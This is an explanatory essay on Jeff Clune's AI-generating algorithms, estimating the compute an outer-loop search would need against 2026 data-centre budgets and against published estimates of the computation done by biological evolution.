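# How much compute an AI-generating algorithm needs, and whether it can be cut to what is affordable today

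## What an AI-generating algorithm is and why its compute needs are disputed

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is a search process intended to produce general AI, meaning, roughly, AI at least as smart as a human. Researchers design the search rather than the AI itself, and the search determines the AI's internal structure, how it learns and what it practises on. The term comes from Jeff Clune, a computer scientist now at the University of British Columbia, who proposed the research programme in *AI-GAs* (2019) and revised the paper in 2020.

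The main weakness of the idea is the amount of compute it needs, because such a search has to train and test a very large number of learners, nearly all of which are useless. Biological evolution, which produced human intelligence, took billions of years and ran across a whole planet. Researchers disagree about whether an artificial search could succeed with far less time and far fewer resources.

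Clune contrasted AI-GAs with what he calls the manual path, which most AI researchers follow. On the manual path, people discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as attention mechanisms, memory modules and better optimisers, and then have to combine them. Clune thought the difficulty of combining them was badly underrated. The successful combinations he cited joined around six to thirteen blocks, while general AI might need dozens or hundreds. He also saw a trend away from hand design. Computer vision researchers spent years writing feature detectors by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook them. An AI-GA extends that trend to the design of the learning system itself.

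### Two loops and three pillars

An AI-GA consists of one loop inside another. The outer loop proposes candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. The inner loop is the learning each candidate does during its own training.

In a toy example, the goal is a robot controller that quickly learns its way around unfamiliar buildings. The outer loop proposes a candidate, a small neural network with a particular wiring and a particular rule for adjusting its connections after each success or failure. Starting with no knowledge of any building, the candidate gets two hundred attempts to find the exit in a simulated building. Its connections change as it learns, and this learning is the inner loop. It then does the same in several more buildings, starting fresh each time, and its average speed of learning becomes its score. This training and testing together make up one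 evaluation. If the score beats those of earlier candidates, the outer loop keeps the design and makes a variant of it, perhaps with an extra memory layer. Only the wiring and the learning rule pass to the next round, without anything the candidate learned about particular buildings.

In the toy case, a person chose the buildings. A full AI-GA would generate those too, so Clune's three "pillars" are the searches for architectures, learning algorithms, and training environments.

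Architecture search was the most mature of them in 2019. Automatic searches had already found networks that beat the best hand-designed ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image-classification benchmarks. Clune conceded that such searches were expensive, but pointed out that training deep networks had also been expensive in 2010.

The search for learning algorithms is usually called meta-learning, and Clune divided it into two families. In one, the learning rule stays fixed and the outer loop searches for starting weights from which a few training steps are enough to master a new task. In the other, the outer loop trains a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next, until the network can learn through that activity without changing its weights during the candidate's lifetime. Both take a lot of compute because the outer loop has to train across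 many tasks and often compute derivatives through a candidate's entire learning process. Clune listed computation and memory among the main limits on how hard and how long the tasks could be.

Clune considered environments the hardest and least studied pillar. He objected to the approach of defining intelligence, measuring it, and rewarding environments that raise it. His example came from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two researchers on evolutionary search, who argued that nobody could breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the search has no differences in score to select on. Worse, a fitness function (the rule for scoring candidates and choosing which to keep) can be deceptive, rewarding early steps that lead to a dead end.

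Clune therefore favoured open-ended search, which has no fixed final goal and keeps producing new challenges and solutions to them, in the hope that general AI will eventually be one of the solutions. POET, an algorithm from his group that generates obstacle courses along with simulated robots that cross them, was a first step. Clune accepted that many of the resulting training curricula might lead nowhere, as long as some did not. The design therefore allows for a good deal of wasted training, which adds to the compute it needs.

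People often call all this an evolutionary approach, and Clune objects to the label. Evolution by mutation and selection is one option for the outer loop. Another is to follow gradients, using calculus to work out which small change to a learner would improve its score. Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of past scores and picks the most promising next trial, is a third, though Clune thought it would need new ideas to cope with searches over very many variables. These methods differ in their search operator, the part that produces the next candidate from earlier ones, and an operator that makes better guesses needs fewer evaluations. (He had a tactical reason too: many machine-learning researchers had written evolutionary methods off, and he did not want them to dismiss AI-GAs by association.)

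Researchers might start an AI-GA with neural networks, populations of agents and a ready-made system of niches, and let the search produce the rest. Clune did not propose starting from the laws of physics and a soup of atoms, as life did. He expected the list of necessary ingredients to be shorter than the manual path's list of building blocks, but he offered that as a hypothesis.

### What Clune claimed about compute

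A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A FLOP count measures total computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Suppose that in the toy case one evaluation takes 10^15 FLOP and the outer loop runs a million evaluations. The search then needs 10^21 FLOP, which would take a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s about twelve days. If each evaluation took three orders of magnitude more compute, the same machine would need about thirty years.

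Clune attached no such numbers to AI-GAs. His 2019 argument is qualitative. He wrote that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, so learning everything from scratch is the only approach known to be capable of working, though he allowed that creating an AI-GA might prove impossible. But evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and AI-GAs would need extraordinary amounts by the standards of the time. He listed this as a major drawback that might keep AI-GAs from becoming practical soon enough to produce general AI first. He granted that the manual path is more compute-efficient. A researcher who rules out a bad architecture by thinking about it, for example, saves the compute needed to train it.

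But he predicted that once researchers understood what environments had contributed to the growth of complexity on Earth, they could reproduce that contribution in a simpler form, which would "shave orders of magnitude" off the total compute. The goal was an AI-GA that did not require "a planet-sized computer".

Clune's remarks on a different route to AI, the detailed simulation of brains, best illustrate what he meant by abstraction. Suppose a fairly ordinary recurrent network could do everything that a column of cells in the neocortex does. A faithful copy of the brain would still require simulating the cells, which would take a great deal of compute, but someone who wanted only the function could run the network instead. Clune is betting that evolution as a whole allows many such substitutions.

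The existence proof shows only that some amount of computation was enough once, which is no reason to think that a much smaller amount would do. To argue that less would be enough, Clune relied on ingredients that he thought researchers had begun to identify, such as rewarding diversity of behaviour and reusing a solution to one problem on another. Experiments had shown that these helped on particular tasks, but none had measured how much computation they saved relative to evolution. The closest result in the paper comes from a system that generates artificial training data, from which a second network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster than from real examples. That speedup is well under one order of magnitude, was achieved on an easy problem, and leaves out the computation used to train the generator.

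On balance, but with "high uncertainty", he thought AI-GAs were more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, though he expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term. He wrote that his confidence in AI-GAs would rise greatly if vastly more compute became available overnight. His view rested partly on an argument from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that the methods that do best in the long run are simple ones that can use massive amounts of computation. On that view, needing a lot of compute is acceptable as long as compute keeps getting cheaper.

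This position depends on how much computation a search would need if it copied nature, and on how much of that a well-designed search could leave out. Someone can accept a very high starting figure and still think general AI is within reach, if the savings are large enough. The starting figure matters a great deal to anyone who doubts those savings. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, estimates that all animal nervous systems up to modern humans performed about 10^41 FLOP. Cutting that by six orders of magnitude would be a major achievement, but the search would still need 10^35 FLOP.

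Critics of data-hungry methods complain that they need enormous numbers of examples to learn what a child picks up from a few. Clune replied that an AI-GA's outer-loop search can be very inefficient and still produce a learner that needs few examples. Evolution was slow and wasteful, yet it produced humans, and a doctor can learn to recognise a new disease from a handful of cases. If that carries over to AI-GAs, the search could be worth the expense because it is paid for once and every later use of the learner is cheap, though somebody must still be able to afford the search.

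### How his view has moved

By the mid-2020s, Clune had become more optimistic that AI-GAs were possible without a planet-sized computer. In the lecture slides *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, which cite work from 2024, he says they are, because of human datasets, which played only a minor part in his reasoning in 2019. He adds that learning to explore from scratch could work in theory but might take forever.

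His example is Video PreTraining (VPT), a 2022 system that plays the video game Minecraft. Online videos of the game show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Clune and his collaborators therefore trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and used the model to label about 70,000 hours of video. They then trained a network of roughly 500 million parameters to imitate the players. Further training by ordinary trial and error could then teach the network to make diamond tools, which takes a human about twenty minutes and 24,000 actions.

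The 2019 paper had already suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet to speed things up. In the slides, human data has become the main answer to the compute problem. This shift also narrows the claim, because Clune's original AI-GA was to bootstrap itself "from scratch". Videos and text record what evolution and human culture have already produced, so a search that starts with them skips much of that process. Its success would reveal little about how much compute repeating the process would take.

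In 2026 Clune went from advocating AI-generating algorithms to building them, as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive). His *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably. When the company launched in May, Clune tied it directly to the 2019 paper and described the approach as likely the fastest path. Recursive says on its home page that the time has come "to massively scale up" self-improving AI. It had raised $650 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In July Amazon announced a $410 million, multi-year agreement under which Recursive will run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud.

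Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a modest outer loop. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. It set records on three benchmarks. Two of these involve training language models that are small or have a fixed budget, so each evaluation needs fairly little compute. People chose the objectives. Clune called this the target-task approach in 2019, and thought it was practical when the goal is close to what the learner can already do but unlikely to work for general AI.

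He has since forecast when self-improving AI might arrive, but he still hasn't estimated the FLOP it would need. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that Clune gives it about a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and 50 percent within five. The five-year figure would be hard to justify if the compute required were anywhere near evolution's, so the forecast implies that he now expects very large savings.

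Other researchers in the same article disagree about whether compute is the obstacle. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving systems for more than three decades, told Schlak that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, thinks the real gap is in verification. He said in June 2026 that models were not yet good enough at judging their own results. If Yang is right, more compute would help less than Schmidhuber supposes, because an outer loop with unreliable scores can try more candidates without getting better at choosing which to keep.

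## How the cost of an outer loop adds up, and what can be afforded in 2026

The compute bill for an AI-GA search is the number of candidates times the cost of training and testing each one, plus the cost of coming up with the candidates. Written out in full:

total FLOP = candidates × tasks per candidate × simulated seconds per task × (agent FLOP per simulated second + environment FLOP per simulated second) + FLOP spent generating candidates

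A simulated second is a second in the candidate's own world, however long the computer takes to produce it.

Invented numbers for the toy robot controller, which has to learn its way around unfamiliar buildings, show how the terms combine. Each candidate has ten tasks, each of which is to learn one building. It makes 200 attempts per building, each lasting 50 simulated seconds, for a total of 10,000 simulated seconds per task. The controller is a network with ten million parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections, and it chooses an action 50 times per simulated second. In a simple network, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per run, as Ajeya Cotra notes in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), her report on how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI. Running the controller therefore takes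 10^9 FLOP per simulated second, and learning from the results roughly triples that to 3×10^9. Suppose that simulating the building, the robot's body and its camera takes another 7×10^9. The agent and its environment then use 10^10 FLOP per simulated second, so one evaluation takes 10 × 10^4 × 10^10 = 10^15 FLOP, and evaluating a million candidates takes 10^21.

### What multiplies and what only adds

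Candidates, tasks, seconds and cost per second all multiply, so savings on them multiply too, and halving all four cuts the total cost by a factor of 16. The costs of the agent and the environment are added together, which limits how much a saving on either can achieve. If the robot's controller cost nothing to run, each evaluation would still cost 70 percent of what it did before, because the simulator would still be running. A researcher who wants a large saving has to reduce the larger of the two costs first, then the other once it becomes the larger.

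Cutting the number of tasks makes candidates harder to compare, because scores are noisy. Suppose one trained controller finds the exit on 50 percent of attempts and another on 52 percent. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 attempts each. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a gap of one percentage point takes about 20,000. As a search goes on and its best candidates score closer together, the outer loop has to test each of them on more attempts or choose the wrong one more often.

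Generating candidates usually takes much less compute than evaluating them. To mutate the robot's controller at random, a computer adds a random number to each parameter, which takes at most about a billion FLOP, a millionth of the compute for the evaluation. But an outer loop that follows gradients has to compute derivatives through the candidate's whole learning process. That typically takes a few times as much compute as the learning itself, so it is better treated as a larger evaluation.

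Generating candidates can take more compute than testing them when the search operator is sophisticated and the tests need little compute. For example, a language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word or word fragment, and produces 100,000 of them while designing one new controller, needs about 2×10^16 FLOP, twenty times as much as testing the controller. But a candidate for general AI would presumably have to learn for years in a rich environment, so evaluation would take most of the compute and the same 2×10^16 FLOP for generation would be negligible.

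### The budgets of 2026

The usual unit of AI computing capacity is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. At its peak it performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. No real workload keeps a chip at its peak, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. A year has about 3.2×10^7 seconds, so one H100 delivers

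10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.2×10^7 s ≈ 1.3×10^22 FLOP a year.

This estimate could be off by about a factor of two in either direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 is about twice as fast, and notes that major AI labs now widely use such formats for training. A search that could also use them would get nearly twice the computation. But small agents in branching simulations tend to run inefficiently on these chips, so utilization might fall well short of 40 percent.

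The largest known training run produced xAI's language model Grok 4 and used about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computation used in AI. Epoch has had only limited data on the leading closed models since early 2025, so larger runs have probably taken place. 10^27 FLOP is therefore a reasonable round figure for the compute a leading company can devote to a search in one project.

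A whole data centre running for a year would provide more. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). At the rate above, it would provide about 1.4×10^28 FLOP a year. No single project is likely to get all of it, because three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor) share the site.

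Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total worldwide sales of AI chips by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Probably 12 to 16 million of those were running, depending on how long buyers take to install them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity has since grown about 2.6 times in a year. If the chips in operation grew at the same rate, 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents are running at the end of 2026. Together they could do 4×10^29 to 5×10^29 FLOP in a year, but one search could use all of that only if every other AI service shut down.

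OpenAI could afford a search of 10^27 FLOP in 2026, but a start-up hardly could. The search would occupy Colossus 2 for about 26 days. Epoch puts the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion, so if the equipment lasts four years, the search would use up roughly $640 million worth of its life, before electricity and staff. Recursive, Clune's company, had raised about that much in total by its launch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

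### A thousand long lives or a trillion short ones

How far 10^27 FLOP goes depends almost entirely on what the candidates are. Suppose each one lives a human lifetime at the speed of a human brain. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and 10^9 seconds is about 32 years, so one life costs

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

The budget then covers a thousand evaluations, generously assuming that simulating the candidate's world takes no compute. If it took as much compute as running the candidate, the budget would cover only 500 evaluations. Cotra also thinks that an artificial system would probably need about ten times as much computation per second as the brain does, which would reduce the original thousand evaluations to a hundred.

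The toy robot takes 10^15 FLOP per evaluation, so the same budget allows 10^12 evaluations, a billion times as many as for the human-like candidate. This difference has two sources. The robot is simulated for 10^5 seconds, a little over a day, compared with 10^9 seconds for the human-like candidate. Each simulated second also takes less compute, at 10^10 FLOP including the environment, compared with 10^15.

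| Budget | FLOP | Human-length lives (10^24 FLOP each) | Toy robot evaluations (10^15 FLOP each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest known training run | 5×10^26 | 500 | 5×10^11 |
| Round figure for one large project | 10^27 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Colossus 2 for a year | 1.4×10^28 | 14,000 | 1.4×10^13 |
| All AI chips in operation, for a year | 4–5×10^29 | 400,000–500,000 | 4–5×10^14 |

Searches over full-sized language models are among those that need the most compute. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, then the world's largest data center, could train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 23 times a month. An outer loop that trained a model of that size from scratch for every candidate could test fewer than 300 candidates a year there.

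Each of the trillion evaluations takes little compute because it tests a small network over a short life. The robot's network has ten million parameters, while Cotra's central estimate for a transformative neural network is about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. A network as small as the robot's may have no room for the abilities the search is supposed to find, and its life is too short for some of those abilities to become useful. A candidate that explores for a month before settling on a strategy, or learns a language so that others can teach it, would do worse in a one-day test than one that memorises corridors, so the outer loop would discard it. The search therefore measures how quickly small networks learn buildings. Someone still has to show that a learning rule that does best at this also does best with thirty million times as many parameters and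 ten thousand times as much experience. It might, since many ideas that researchers test on small models carry over to larger ones, but the trillion evaluations provide no evidence of this because none of them involves a large network or a long life.

Cotra discusses a similar problem using the term "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long a learner has to act before it can tell whether it acted well. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word but could be years for running a company. She thinks useful work such as handling customer-service calls needs only short horizons, but transformative AI may need long ones, because natural selection may have shaped some human abilities over generations that each lasted years. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, and calls this her biggest source of uncertainty. In the cost formula, the horizon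 sets the minimum number of simulated seconds per task. A search that simulates fewer seconds saves money by scoring candidates before it can tell how well they did.

The high-compute example also has a hidden assumption, that one lifetime of experience is enough. It is enough for a human, whose brain has a learning system that evolution had already improved. Cotra separately estimated the compute needed to train a single transformative model, with no outer loop, if it learns roughly the way neural networks did in 2020. She multiplied the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, the number of seconds in one effective horizon, and the number of horizons' worth of data it needs, which grows with the number of parameters. Her median estimate was between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. Even the low end equals the compute of ten million human lifetimes, and would take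 all the AI chips in the world together at least twenty years.

Those figures may well be too high. Companies now pay large sums for programming by models trained with something like 10^27 FLOP, although such models start from a vast store of human writing, which a search from scratch would not have. Still, the gap between 10^24 and 10^31 matters for an AI-GA. The outer loop can give each candidate only one lifetime, which takes only 10^24 FLOP however badly the candidate learns. But if the early candidates learn as slowly as Cotra's networks, they may all learn so little in that lifetime that their scores hardly differ, leaving little basis for selecting among them. The search would then need either longer lifetimes at the start or easier tests, which might not lead in the right direction.

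### Why more chips do not always make a search faster

A data centre can evaluate thousands of candidates at once, but it has to evaluate a parent before its child, because the parent's score decides whether the child will exist. More chips allow larger generations, but each generation still can't start until the previous one has finished.

A designer can't save time by replacing successive generations with one large batch of designs tried side by side, because the search would then need far too many candidates. Suppose a good controller needs ten separate improvements, and a random change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the next one. If each improvement raises the score, the outer loop can find the first, keep it, and start looking for the second, so it needs about 10,000 candidates in total. A search without feedback has to find all ten at once, which would take about 10^30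 candidates. At 10^24 FLOP each, even 10,000 candidates would occupy Colossus 2 for more than eight months.

The shortest possible time for a search is therefore the number of generations multiplied by the time one evaluation takes. Evaluations are hard to speed up because the events inside them also happen in order. The robot's ten buildings can run in parallel, since it starts afresh in each. But its 500,000 steps within a building must run one after another, because what its camera shows at each step depends on where it has just moved. If a step takes a tenth of a millisecond, a building takes 50 seconds, so with overhead a generation takes about a minute. Colossus 2 would need 26 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, which is enough time for about 37,000 generations. To complete its trillion evaluations in that time, the search would have to test some 27 million candidates in every generation,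 and most of those would probably be redundant. A population that large helps to find rare improvements, but it doesn't help to test what could be built on them, because that takes further generations.

The wait is much longer for human-length lives, since one generation takes 32 years at real-time speed. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worth it economically, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. To fit the thousand lives into nine months, each life has to run about 420 times faster than real time if there are ten generations of a hundred, or 4,200 times faster if there are a hundred generations of ten. The total computation is the same in both cases.

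At that second speed, a network that acts ten times per simulated second would have to complete 42,000 steps per real second, or one every 24 microseconds. Each step takes about 10^14 operations, which would have to be spread over roughly ten thousand chips that exchange intermediate results several times during the step. Current hardware almost certainly can't do this for a brain-sized network. Cotra faced the same constraint with a single learner. She normally assumed that 0.1 to 10 steps per second were enough for a model working at human speed, but expected that training one on a long-horizon problem would require thousands per second, because otherwise it would take too long.

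One way around the problem is to replace each candidate as soon as its evaluation ends, so that fast candidates don't wait for slow ones. This keeps the chips busy, but a line of descent still takes as long as all the lifetimes in it added together. Designers can also run many copies of the same candidate in parallel and pool what they learn, as developers often do when they train game-playing agents. A thousand copies can gather a thousand days of experience in one day. But no single copy has lived for a thousand days, so pooling is of little help with abilities that only show up over a long stretch of continuous experience.

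### Where a reduction has to come from

Nobody knows how many candidates a search for general AI would have to go through. A billion candidates, each living a human-length life, would take 10^33 FLOP, about 70,000 times what Colossus 2 can do in a year. But savings multiply. Cutting the number of candidates a hundredfold, the experience each one needs a hundredfold, and the compute per second of experience tenfold would reduce the total by a factor of 100,000, to less than a year of Colossus 2's compute.

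Any such reduction has to act on one of four terms: the number of candidates, the tasks each one attempts, the simulated seconds each task lasts, and the computation each second takes for the agent and its environment. These terms affect one another. A language model that proposes better candidates reduces the number needed but uses more computation per proposal than random mutation. Fewer tasks make the scores noisier, so the outer loop discards more good candidates and has to try more of them to make the same progress. Shorter tasks favour candidates that learn fast and then stop. A cruder simulator reduces the computation per second, but candidates may learn to exploit its errors instead of learning anything that works outside it. A tenfold reduction in one term therefore saves less than tenfold overall if it makes another term grow, so the saving has to be measured by comparing the total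 computation needed to reach the same result.

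## Estimates of the computation done by biological evolution

Evolution has already produced general intelligence once, so one way to guess how much computation an outer loop might need is to estimate how much evolution did. Published estimates run from about 10^37 to 10^60 operations. Much of this spread arises because they count different things, such as the activity of neurons, the energy in sunlight, the motion of atoms, or the making and breaking of chemical bonds. Estimates based on neurons are the most useful for an AI-GA, because an animal's neurons are the closest thing in nature to a candidate's network.

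### Two counts of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked how fast a computer would need to be to repeat the work of every nervous system in history in one year. They left out the rest of biology because engineers whose machines run on electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They counted neurons rather than animals because a test of intelligence would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

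Shulman and Bostrom started from the 10^19 insects alive today and gave each one 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 10^24. This is deliberately generous, because although a honeybee has nearly a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to cover everything else with a nervous system, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans barely affect the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

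The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation must include. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each cell into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as Hodgkin–Huxley. Per neuron, models that treat whole groups of neurons as units take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model. The estimates range from about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

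Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running it 10^9 times faster than it happened. With the most detailed models, the computer needs

10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s,

and with the cheapest it needs

10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10^31 to 10^44. The top matches their factors, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. For 10^31 to be right, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the least compute-intensive models twice.

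Their comparison with real computers also fits 10^34 better than the low end they printed. The fastest machine of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and computers were gaining an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of such progress would not close the gap. But a century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOP/s, which is about the low end they printed. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018), a review of what artificial evolution has achieved, reprinted the whole passage without correcting the figure.

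Multiplying these speeds by the 3.2×10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation: 3×10^41 FLOP with the least compute-intensive models, 3×10^44 with simple neurons, 4×10^47 with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and up to 4×10^51 with the most detailed models. These totals don't depend on the length of the run, since a computer given ten years instead of one could run at a tenth of the speed.

Cotra's estimate, which she calls the evolution anchor, starts with nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she used 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. She assumed that a nematode's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, slightly more than one operation per synapse per second, which gives about 10^25 FLOP/s for all nematodes together.

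She then compared this with the largest brains. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms. But there were far fewer people for almost all of human history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same. Cotra therefore treated the average animal as a nematode and applied 10^25 FLOP/s to the whole period since neurons appeared. She dated that to about 6×10^8 years ago, when animals split from other complex life, and rounded the time to 10^16 seconds:

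10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

With simple neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about 3,000 times larger than Cotra's. They allowed a billion years, or 3.2×10^16 seconds, which accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of a thousand is a difference in FLOP per second, and it comes roughly equally from the number of neurons and the FLOP/s per neuron. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3×10^23 neurons in total, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, a thirtieth of the 1,000 that a simple model uses.

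The two neuron counts differ fairly little once both are corrected for what they leave out. If Cotra had included 10^24 insect neurons, using her own figure for computation per neuron, her estimated rate of computation would have risen about fourfold. Shulman and Bostrom applied today's insect population to a billion years, although insects have existed for less than half that time.

The compute needed to simulate each neuron is much harder to settle, because nobody knows which details of a neuron's behaviour matter for intelligence. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), a review of the criticisms of Cotra's figure, gives a range of estimates from 10^12 to 7×10^21 FLOP/s even for the human brain. If the estimate for a worm's neurons were wrong by a few orders of magnitude, the 10^41 figure would be wrong by the same factor.

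Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this estimate than on any of her others. She thought it might be too low because it leaves out the cells that came before true neurons. For animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the nervous system. But she expected researchers to find ways to improve on natural selection, which would make 10^41 more than they needed. She left the figure unchanged partly so that these errors would offset each other, and called this "an easy fudge".

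Even so, 10^41 FLOP is far beyond present computers, and would be even if the estimate were several orders of magnitude too high. The largest known training run used 5×10^26 FLOP, which equals about 50 seconds of animal life at Cotra's rate. All the AI chips running at the end of 2026 could do about half a day's worth of that computation in a year, and would need about 200 billion years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

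The total also depends on where the count begins. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives estimates for three shorter stretches of evolution. The evolution of mammals, represented by a million generations of a billion individuals, comes to between 10^39 and 10^43 FLOP. *Homo sapiens* alone, with 100,000 generations of a million individuals, comes to between 10^35 and 10^39 FLOP. Recent history, with 1,000 generations of 10,000 individuals, comes to between 10^31 and 10^35 FLOP. The lower figure in each range works out to 10^24 FLOP per individual, the same as one human-length life at Cotra's central estimate for the brain. But a search can start at one of these later points only if researchers can supply what evolution had already built by then. To start with the first humans, they would need the equivalent of an early human brain, which is most of what the search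 is meant to produce.

### Simulating the world as well as the animals

Neurons respond to what an animal sees, smells and bumps into, so rerunning evolution would require simulating an environment as well as brains. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for the outer loop covers running the agents but not simulating their environment.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. He gave the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose developers had to simulate the board as well as the network that chose the moves. He thought the omission might make Cotra's figure too low by many orders of magnitude, but he did not offer a corrected total, because he could not say how detailed a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

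Jennifer Lin had raised the same problem a few months earlier in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022). She argued that a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment and simulated bodies with senses and limbs. She thought these might account for a significant fraction of the total computation, but did not estimate how much. She also doubted that anyone could yet specify the range of brain designs that evolution explored. Brains have feedback connections running in many directions, and their wiring changes during life, whereas most artificial networks keep the wiring their designers chose. A search over too narrow a range of designs would miss the right one however much computation it used.

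In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that evolution had a physically realistic environment without having to simulate it, and that a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would be utterly infeasible. They also considered avoiding simulation by putting the evolving minds into robots in the real world, but robots have to act in real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years to repeat. They thought that a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence, and that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably do better with less computation.

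Sempere gave two reference points for the compute needed to simulate an environment. The recommended hardware for Minecraft performs about 5×10^11 FLOP/s, and a £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather and climate prediction performs 6×10^16 FLOP/s. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, these would use 5×10^27 and 6×10^32 FLOP, which would add almost nothing to 10^41 FLOP. But neither simulates an adequate environment for evolving animals. The Minecraft computer renders only one player's surroundings, and the supercomputer simulates only the atmosphere, without soil, food or predators.

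A reply in the comments on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”* estimates how much computation could go to simulating the environment. If the animals' neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, using as much again for the environment would only double the total, leaving it at the same order of magnitude. The commenter allowed a little less, 4×10^24 FLOP/s. Divided over the Earth's surface of 5×10^14 square metres, this gives about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres across would get 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card provides. The commenter thought that would probably be enough for detailed physics. Simulating a smaller planet would allow more computation per square metre, and so would using most of the computation in the places that have animals.

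The reply is weaker for the worms, which account for most of the computation in Cotra's estimate. With 10^21 of them on the planet, each ten-metre square contains about 200 million, so each worm's share of the graphics card is only about 5,000 FLOP/s. That share has to simulate its body, the soil around it and whatever it eats. The commenter acknowledged this problem and calculated that giving every worm a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the total by seven orders of magnitude to about 10^48 FLOP, nearly all of it for simulating the environment.

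Whether simulating the environment adds much computation therefore depends on the size of the animal's brain. If each worm's surroundings were simulated on a separate graphics card running at 10^12 FLOP/s, they would take ten million times as much computation as its nervous system. The same card would add only 0.1% to the 10^15 FLOP/s of a human-sized brain. The commenter did not think the worms mattered much, and a search without them would probably have enough compute to simulate an environment for its larger animals. But the 10^41 estimate is for a search that includes the worms, so the neurons in a search without them would need a separate count.

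Another participant quoted Cotra's reasons for leaving the environment's computation out of her estimate. She expected running the model to take most of the computation in any training run, and was most confident of this for models that only handle text, images or video. She was less sure about rich simulated worlds, but noted that game-playing agents took roughly as much computation as the games. If that ratio held for a rerun of evolution, including the environment would roughly double the total computation. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that it would hold for simple animals in a complicated ecosystem.

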